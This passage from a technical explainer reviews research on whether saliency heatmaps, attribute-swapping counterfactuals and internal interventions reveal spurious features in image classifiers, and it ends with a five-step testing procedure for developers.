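| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the pneumonia task, GradMask's heatmaps were the best placed, but its predictions were no better than guessing. ActDiff had the highest AUC, though its heatmaps were placed slightly worse than those from ordinary training. On the heart task, masked training had the highest AUC, but its heatmap overlap hardly changed. Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that saliency maps can show whether a network has overfitted, and suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be tied to a location in the image.

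The maps carried some information. When the researchers removed the link between disease and hospital from the data, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 on the heart task, and overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.48. Removing the link between disease and view raised AUC on the pneumonia task from 0.20 to 0.76, and overlap from 0.10 to 0.17. A developer who could compare the two networks might have noticed the difference, but with only one network it would be hard to know whether an overlap of 0.40 is good or bad.

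The study is limited by its small training sets and severe shifts. The mask for the heart task was only a circle that hid the edges of the image, so good overlap with it does not mean that the heat was on the heart. The masks also cannot rule out a spurious feature inside the marked area, which Viviano and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for their results. They used input gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients between a blank picture and the real one) and occlusion, but not Grad-CAM, though an attribute that affects the marked area itself would be a problem for Grad-CAM too.

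### When nobody knows what to look for

In these experiments, the researchers knew what the spurious feature was. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know. They planted three signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each signal accompanied one class in the training data.

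To confirm that a network has learned a signal, they define a *spurious score*. They take pictures that lack the signal and that the network does not assign to the signal's class, add the signal, and measure the fraction that switch to that class. If 180 of 200 pictures switch, the score is 0.90. They call a network spurious if its score is above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it is below 0.1 for all signals and classes. The score measures reliance directly, but only for a signal that someone has thought of.

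They then compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag in hand X-rays.

| Measure | What it compares | Good result | Input gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious network's maps of tagged pictures with a map of the tag alone | High | 0.65 | 0.81 |
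| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks' maps of clean pictures | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal networks' maps of tagged pictures | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the tag | Normal network's maps of tagged pictures with a map of the tag alone | Low | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was present and the network relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the network did not rely on it. Someone who sees the tag highlighted could therefore reject a sound network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

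Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of clean pictures do not reveal an unknown signal. The figure of 0.37 for the input gradient does mean that the two networks' maps of clean pictures looked rather different, but the difference would help only someone who had a normal network for comparison and could tell which map was the suspicious one.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network for classifying dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had been told about possible spurious signals and others had not. They saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation:

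- SmoothGrad, a heatmap that averages the gradients over noisy copies of a picture.
- A list of the training pictures with the most influence on the prediction.
- TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user has named, such as stripes.

People who saw only predictions gave spurious networks a median rating of 4. SmoothGrad lowered it to 3, whether or not people knew about the signals, while the rating for normal networks stayed at 4. So the heatmaps made people somewhat more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so people did not reject the spurious networks. Only people who saw TCAV and knew about the signals rated spurious networks 2.

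None of this work tested Grad-CAM. It used input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation had failed the original randomisation tests that Grad-CAM passed, so the false-alarm rates may differ for Grad-CAM, and Birchfield's small test found no false alarms. The difficulty with clean pictures is more likely to apply to Grad-CAM too, as the sheep example suggests.

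### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that explanations may contain the information even if people fail to notice it. They also criticise the measures. In a test with artificial heatmaps, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, barely below the ideal map's 1.000.

Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell from a single heatmap whether a network relies on a planted signal. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 60 networks. Its test accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing gives 50%.

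The heatmaps came from integrated gradients. The table gives the accuracy on dSprites and 3dshapes, a dataset of synthetic images of solid shapes. The "unrelated" columns cover only images without the signal, from classes that were not paired with the signal in training.

| Planted signal | dSprites, all | dSprites, unrelated | 3dshapes, all | 3dshapes, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
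| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The most striking result is that, on 3dshapes, the detector was almost always right even with heatmaps of the unrelated pictures. Both kinds of network should use only the shape in these pictures, so even an ideal heatmap, with heat exactly where the evidence is, would not help distinguish them. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the difference in the maps.

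This result is consistent with the study with people, but it does not yet give developers a way to find unknown signals. The detector learned from 70 networks with the same planted signal as the ones it had to classify. A developer who could build such a training set would already know what to look for. The detector may also have recognised other traces of training on altered pictures rather than reliance on the signal. It would be more useful to train the detector on some signals and test it on a different one.

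### What a heatmap supports, case by case

A heatmap is most informative when the developer already suspects a feature. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing pictures that contain the suspected feature and making heatmaps for the class that the feature accompanied in training. It also helps to make the same heatmaps for a network known not to use the feature, since heat on the feature is weak evidence of reliance if that network produces it too.

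The conclusions below assume that the heatmap method locates evidence correctly. Grad-CAM provably does so at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, at the resolution of that layer's grid.

| What the developer sees | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heat on a suspected feature, such as a hospital tag | Something at that location raises the score for the mapped class | Whether the prediction would change without it |
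| Heat on the object | Something on the object raises the score | Whether this is shape, colour or texture, and whether it is stable |
| Heat on the background | Something in the background raises the score | Whether its link to the label holds in the new domain |
| No heat on a suspected feature that is in the picture | The feature does not raise this score much, compared with the hottest areas | Whether it lowers the score or affects another class |
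| A reassuring map of a picture without the suspected feature | The network has some other evidence for the class | Whether it relies on the feature when the feature is there |
| Any map, when the suspected attribute affects the whole picture, such as scanner contrast | Where the evidence lies | Whether the attribute is part of that evidence |
| Heat closer to the object after a change in training | The location of the evidence has changed | Whether accuracy in a new domain has improved |

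## Changing one attribute at a time to find what drives a decision

A heatmap describes how a network scored one picture. Reliance concerns what the network would have answered if the picture had been different. To measure it, a developer makes a second version of each picture in which one attribute has changed and the rest has not, and counts how often the prediction changes:

flip rate = (number of pictures whose predicted class changes) / (number of pictures edited).

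*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity counterfactual disparity. Measuring it requires no labels and no access to the inside of the network.

In a hypothetical example, two networks sort red and green digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A developer takes 200 pictures and makes two edited copies of each, the first with only the colour switched and the second with only the digit replaced by one from the opposite group.

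| Change | Flips in network A | Flips in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Colour swapped, shape fixed | 164 (82%) | 6 (3%) |
| Shape swapped, colour fixed | 22 (11%) | 190 (95%) |

Network A relies mainly on colour and network B on shape. The developer needs both rows, because a network that gave every picture the same label would also have a low flip rate for colour.

Counting flips misses changes in confidence. The predictor that is most accurate on Coloured MNIST's pooled training data always changes its answer when the colour changes and never when the shape does. But if the two cues agreed at first, swapping the shape lowers its confidence from 94% to 65%. The average change in the score is therefore worth recording too.

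A network may also need only one of two cues to give an answer. If it answers "cow" whenever it detects either a cow's outline or grass, then removing only one of them from a picture that contains both won't change the answer. On such pictures, the flip rate for each cue is zero, and the developer has to remove both cues together to see their effect.

### Present, used and harmful

A linear classifier may recover an attribute from a representation even when the network itself makes little use of it. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this with hybrid pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. A linear classifier using the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early image network, could identify the shape in 77.9% of the pictures and the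 texture in 65.6%. AlexNet's answer matched the shape in 19.3% and the texture in 32.1%. The classifier was trained on hybrids and AlexNet was not, so 77.9% and 19.3% are not directly comparable. But this difference in training does not easily explain why shape was easier to decode than texture yet matched fewer of AlexNet's answers.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that how well a classifier can decode information from a token does not reliably show whether the network uses that information. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, then copied one token's internal values from one picture's run into another's. In the last layers, a linear classifier could read the total count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, but copying that token did not change the answer, partly because the network answers from a separate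 class token. In the middle layers, decoding was much less accurate, but copying the token of an object present in both pictures from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2.

A high flip rate shows that a classifier relies on an attribute, but not whether that reliance is harmful. On Coloured MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour has a flip rate of 100% for colour in every domain, including the two where it is usually right. Whether it will be right in a new domain depends on how colour correlates with the label there, which the flip rate doesn't measure.

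The origin of a correlation gives some indication of whether it will hold in other data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world, such as that between waterbirds and water, from those that sampling creates. If only the waterbird pictures in a dataset carry a photographer's signature, the correlation between the signature and waterbirds probably won't hold in other datasets.

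### What an edit leaves unchanged

Jung and colleagues show that a network with a low flip rate can still rely on a related feature. They edited photographs of celebrities to change facial hair, jawline and other features linked to sex, and tested networks that detect blond hair. Ordinary training gave a flip rate of 10.3%, and a method that penalises different predictions for the two versions of a face reduced it to 2.5%. But the method also increased the largest gap between men and women with the same true hair colour in how often the network gave a particular answer, from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points.

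The edits did not change hair length, which differs between men and women in the original photographs. A network can ignore the jawline and still treat long hair as a sign of blondness, and the flip rate would not show this because it covers only the features that the edits changed.

Sometimes the edit changes more than the intended attribute. Five annotators checked the 720 edited CelebA pairs, and only 230 passed. Because the editing software tended to remove makeup from women's faces, the annotators also accepted pairs in which makeup had changed, so some flips may be due to makeup. The method with the fewest flips was trained on pictures from the same software and could have learned to ignore the traces it typically leaves.

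### Swapping the background

Backgrounds are easier to isolate. ImageNet-9, a collection of photographs in nine broad classes, includes one version with each object on a background from its own class and another with each object on a random background from any class. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs the two versions so that the object's pixels, size and position are identical. Both pictures are composites, so the pasted edges are unlikely to cause a flip in the predicted class. If the classes are equally common, about one in nine random backgrounds still comes from the object's own class, which slightly lowers the flip rate. *Inference Dynamics* repeats the comparison with a neutral background to check that the result does not depend on the replacement scene.

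To make such pairs from their own photographs, developers have to cut out the object, fill the hole and paste objects onto other backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates these steps to produce training pictures. A filled background can still hold cues to the original class, as some did in *Corner Cases* even after the researchers had widened the mask around each object and filled it.

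The filling software can also alter the rest of the picture. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), a linear classifier that used only the frequency pattern of the supposedly untouched background could tell real from filled pictures with an AUC of 0.941. After the researchers copied the original background pixels back, the AUC fell to 0.500, no better than guessing. Developers can also restore the original background pixels, or put both pictures in each pair through the same software.

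### Generated counterfactuals

Changing an attribute such as age usually requires an image generator, which has learned correlations of its own. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows an earlier method that put dark patches on some women's chins when it made them look older, because age and beards went together among the men in its training data. If a classifier's output changes for such a picture, the cause could be the wrinkles or the dark patches.

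A generator may also fail to make the requested edit. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), two methods had to add beards to women's faces, a rare combination in CelebA. The flip rate was 74.8% for one method and 1.3% for the other. The second method had left the faces almost unchanged, so its low flip rate didn't show how the classifier responds to beards. Researchers therefore need to look at the edited images before interpreting the flip rates.

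Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, use other classifiers to identify what an edit has changed. Their method has four steps:

1. Encode a picture as a list of numbers with an autoencoder, a network that can also turn such a list back into a picture.
2. Move the list in the direction that lowers the output of the classifier under test, until the output has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise.
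3. Decode the new list into a picture and give it to classifiers for other attributes.
4. For each of these, compute the *relative change*, which is the change in its output divided by the change in the output of the classifier under test.

For example, if the output for "smiling" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the output for "arched eyebrows" falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the relative change is 0.5. A value near 0 suggests that the two classifiers use different features.

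To check the method, Cohen and colleagues built a biased smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the eyebrow output to the smile output. In their example picture, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The method detected the bias, but 0.97 is a poor measure of its size, since the eyebrow output had less than a third of the weight of the smile output.

Correlations between attributes in the data did not reliably show which attributes a classifier used. Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in the labels, but their classifiers showed little alignment. The classifiers for pointy noses and smiles were strongly aligned, even though those labels were only weakly correlated. Because these classifiers differ only in their last layer, some of the alignment may come from the features they share.

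On Waterbirds, the relative change for a water-background classifier was 0.35 with ordinary training and 0.25 with Group DRO. On pictures that reversed the usual link between bird and background, AUC was 0.69 with ordinary training and 0.92 with Group DRO. As expected, the lower relative change went with the higher AUC, although the autoencoder had trouble altering birds. The measure also depends on the other classifiers detecting what they are meant to detect. A cow classifier and a chicken classifier will appear aligned if both respond to beaches, and a classifier meant to detect beaches will fail to reveal a cow classifier's reliance on them if it actually detects cows.

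### Suppressing texture, shape or colour

Another option is to remove most of an attribute from the picture and measure how much accuracy is left. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used this method to re-examine the claim that convolutional networks classify mainly by texture. To suppress texture, they blurred fine detail but kept edges. To remove colour, they converted the pictures to grey. To disrupt shape, they cut the pictures into squares and shuffled them, with a 3 × 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

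| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. But by their own measures, the blur left 52% of the texture, while shuffling on the finer grid left only 18% of the shape. Because the edits differ in strength, a larger loss from shuffling is not enough to show that shape matters more. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the squares. Comparisons within a column are safer because every network received the same edit, though some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways and may have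 prepared the network for it.

The original evidence for texture bias has problems too. It came from hybrid pictures, and the usual score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either shape or texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape matches and 2% texture matches gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. In Hermann and colleagues' results, two versions of AlexNet with different training scored 29.8% and 29.9%, but one matched the shape in 17.5% of pictures and the other in 12.6%. Kim and colleagues also found that when all of a network's classes were allowed as answers, only 4% of answers to hybrids matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. Most matched neither, so the hybrids give a narrow view of how these networks classify ordinary photographs.

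The differences between fields may be more useful to a developer than a general conclusion about texture. Burgert and colleagues found that the performance of networks for everyday photographs dropped most when shape was disrupted. Networks for satellite images were more sensitive to the loss of texture than networks in the other fields, and networks for medical images were more sensitive to the loss of colour. Colour can be a sign of disease in a tissue sample, but it also varies with the stain, and suppressing colour cannot show which of the two a network relies on.

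### Pictures that show only the suspect

The edits so far test whether a network needs a feature, but one can also test whether the feature alone is enough for the network to predict a class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) does this with real photographs that contain the feature but not the object, such as bird feeders without hummingbirds and graffiti without freight cars. Using such photographs avoids the flaws of masking, which can leave a hidden object recognisable from its outline.

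To find possible spurious features, they split each class score of a ResNet-50 into a sum of components. A person then examined ten components per class, looking at the training pictures that activated each one most, a synthetic picture that maximised it, and Grad-CAM maps. The person spent about 45 seconds per class and found 322 spurious features in 233 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The bird feeder was clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%.

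Spurious ImageNet covers 100 of these features, with 75 photographs for each that contain the feature but not the class. It measures the chance that a network gives a picture of the class a higher class probability than a picture of the feature alone. A network that ignores the feature should score close to 1. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, averaged 0.803 after training on ImageNet and 0.910 after pretraining on a larger collection in which some of the features, including bird feeders, are also classes.

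The test includes a photograph only if at least two of four selected classifiers misclassified it as the class, so it overstates how often those four misclassify such photographs. The score also measures how a network ranks photographs, not whether it labels them correctly. A network that gives every feeder a 90% probability of being a hummingbird and every real hummingbird 99% gets a perfect score of 1, even though it labels every feeder a hummingbird.

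### Intervening inside the network

Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the suspect components from the class scores wherever they raised the score. The ResNet-50's result on Spurious ImageNet rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%, so the network had been using those components. When they transferred the correction to ConvNeXt-L, its Spurious ImageNet result rose only from 0.803 to 0.819, perhaps because the matching directions did not fully capture the features.

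Removing any part of a representation can do some damage. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control for this, in which Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used random controls in a language model and concluded that many features that help a linear classifier detect deception have little effect on the model's behaviour.

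If most pneumonia cases in the data come from one hospital, a linear classifier trained to identify the hospital will partly learn signs of pneumonia. Removing the classifier's direction can then change the diagnosis even if the network ignores the hospital, and a random control does not rule this out. Training the classifier on data where pneumonia is equally common at each hospital reduces the risk.

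Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, turn internal changes back into pictures so that people can see what each direction means. They tested a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, using a ready-made dictionary of 6,144 directions from another network. The most active direction, "trains", did not help explain the decision. When they ranked directions by how many decoded edits flipped the classifier's prediction, railway tracks and graffiti ranked just below a direction that changed the car itself. Training the classifier not to rely on tracks raised its average accuracy over the combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%.

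*Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (Cheng and Li, January 2026) proposed scoring segments of a representation by intervening on them. It avoids single coordinates because they have no fixed meaning. A network could store shape and colour separately, or store their sum and difference, and make the same predictions. If it stores the sum and difference, replacing one number changes both shape and colour.

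For each segment, they make two changes. They replace the segment with one from another picture, and they keep the segment but replace everything else. The joint score is the share of pictures for which all of the following hold:

- the original prediction is correct
- it becomes wrong when the segment is replaced
- it is correct when only the segment is kept.

The method chooses segments using related scores from the worst training domain, then trains a new classifier on the best few. On digits with unfamiliar changes such as inverted brightness, three segments averaged 87.4% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for ordinary training. On PACS, with two domains for training and two for testing, the averages were 91.4% and 83.5%. The experiments did not include a comparison with randomly chosen segments, so they don't show how much the scores contributed.

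The scores measure which features the classifier uses in the training domains, and these can be spurious. For example, a Coloured MNIST classifier might use only colour, where colour and shape are in separate segments. It is right on 85% of the training pictures, and a replacement colour differs from the original about half the time, so colour gets a joint score of about 42%. Shape gets 0 because the classifier ignores it. Cheng and Li's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the causal features fully determine the label.

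### From suspicion to test

A developer can combine heatmaps, interventions and held-out domains in five steps, shown here for a hospital tag on X-rays. The numbers are invented.

1. *Find a suspect.* Make heatmaps for pictures from every training domain and look for heat that recurs outside the anatomy, such as on the tag. Add attributes that a heatmap cannot isolate, such as scanner contrast.
2. *Change only the suspect.* Paint over the tag in 300 pictures and, as a control, paint over an equally large patch of empty background in the same pictures. Have someone check the edits.
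3. *Compare the flips.* If 42 predictions change without the tag and 6 change in the control, the rates are 14% and 2%, and most of the flips are due to the tag. With no flips at all in 300 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.
4. *Add the suspect.* Paste the tag onto pictures that lack it, as in the spurious score described earlier. Reliance may show up only when the feature is added.
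5. *Repeat the removal in a held-out domain with labels.* Suppose 40 of 500 predictions change, 31 from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong. Removing the tag then raises accuracy by 4.4 points, so reliance on it does harm in that hospital. If the numbers were reversed, the tag would be helping there. Because the sign can differ between hospitals, it is worth repeating this step with each available domain held out in turn, retraining the network each time.
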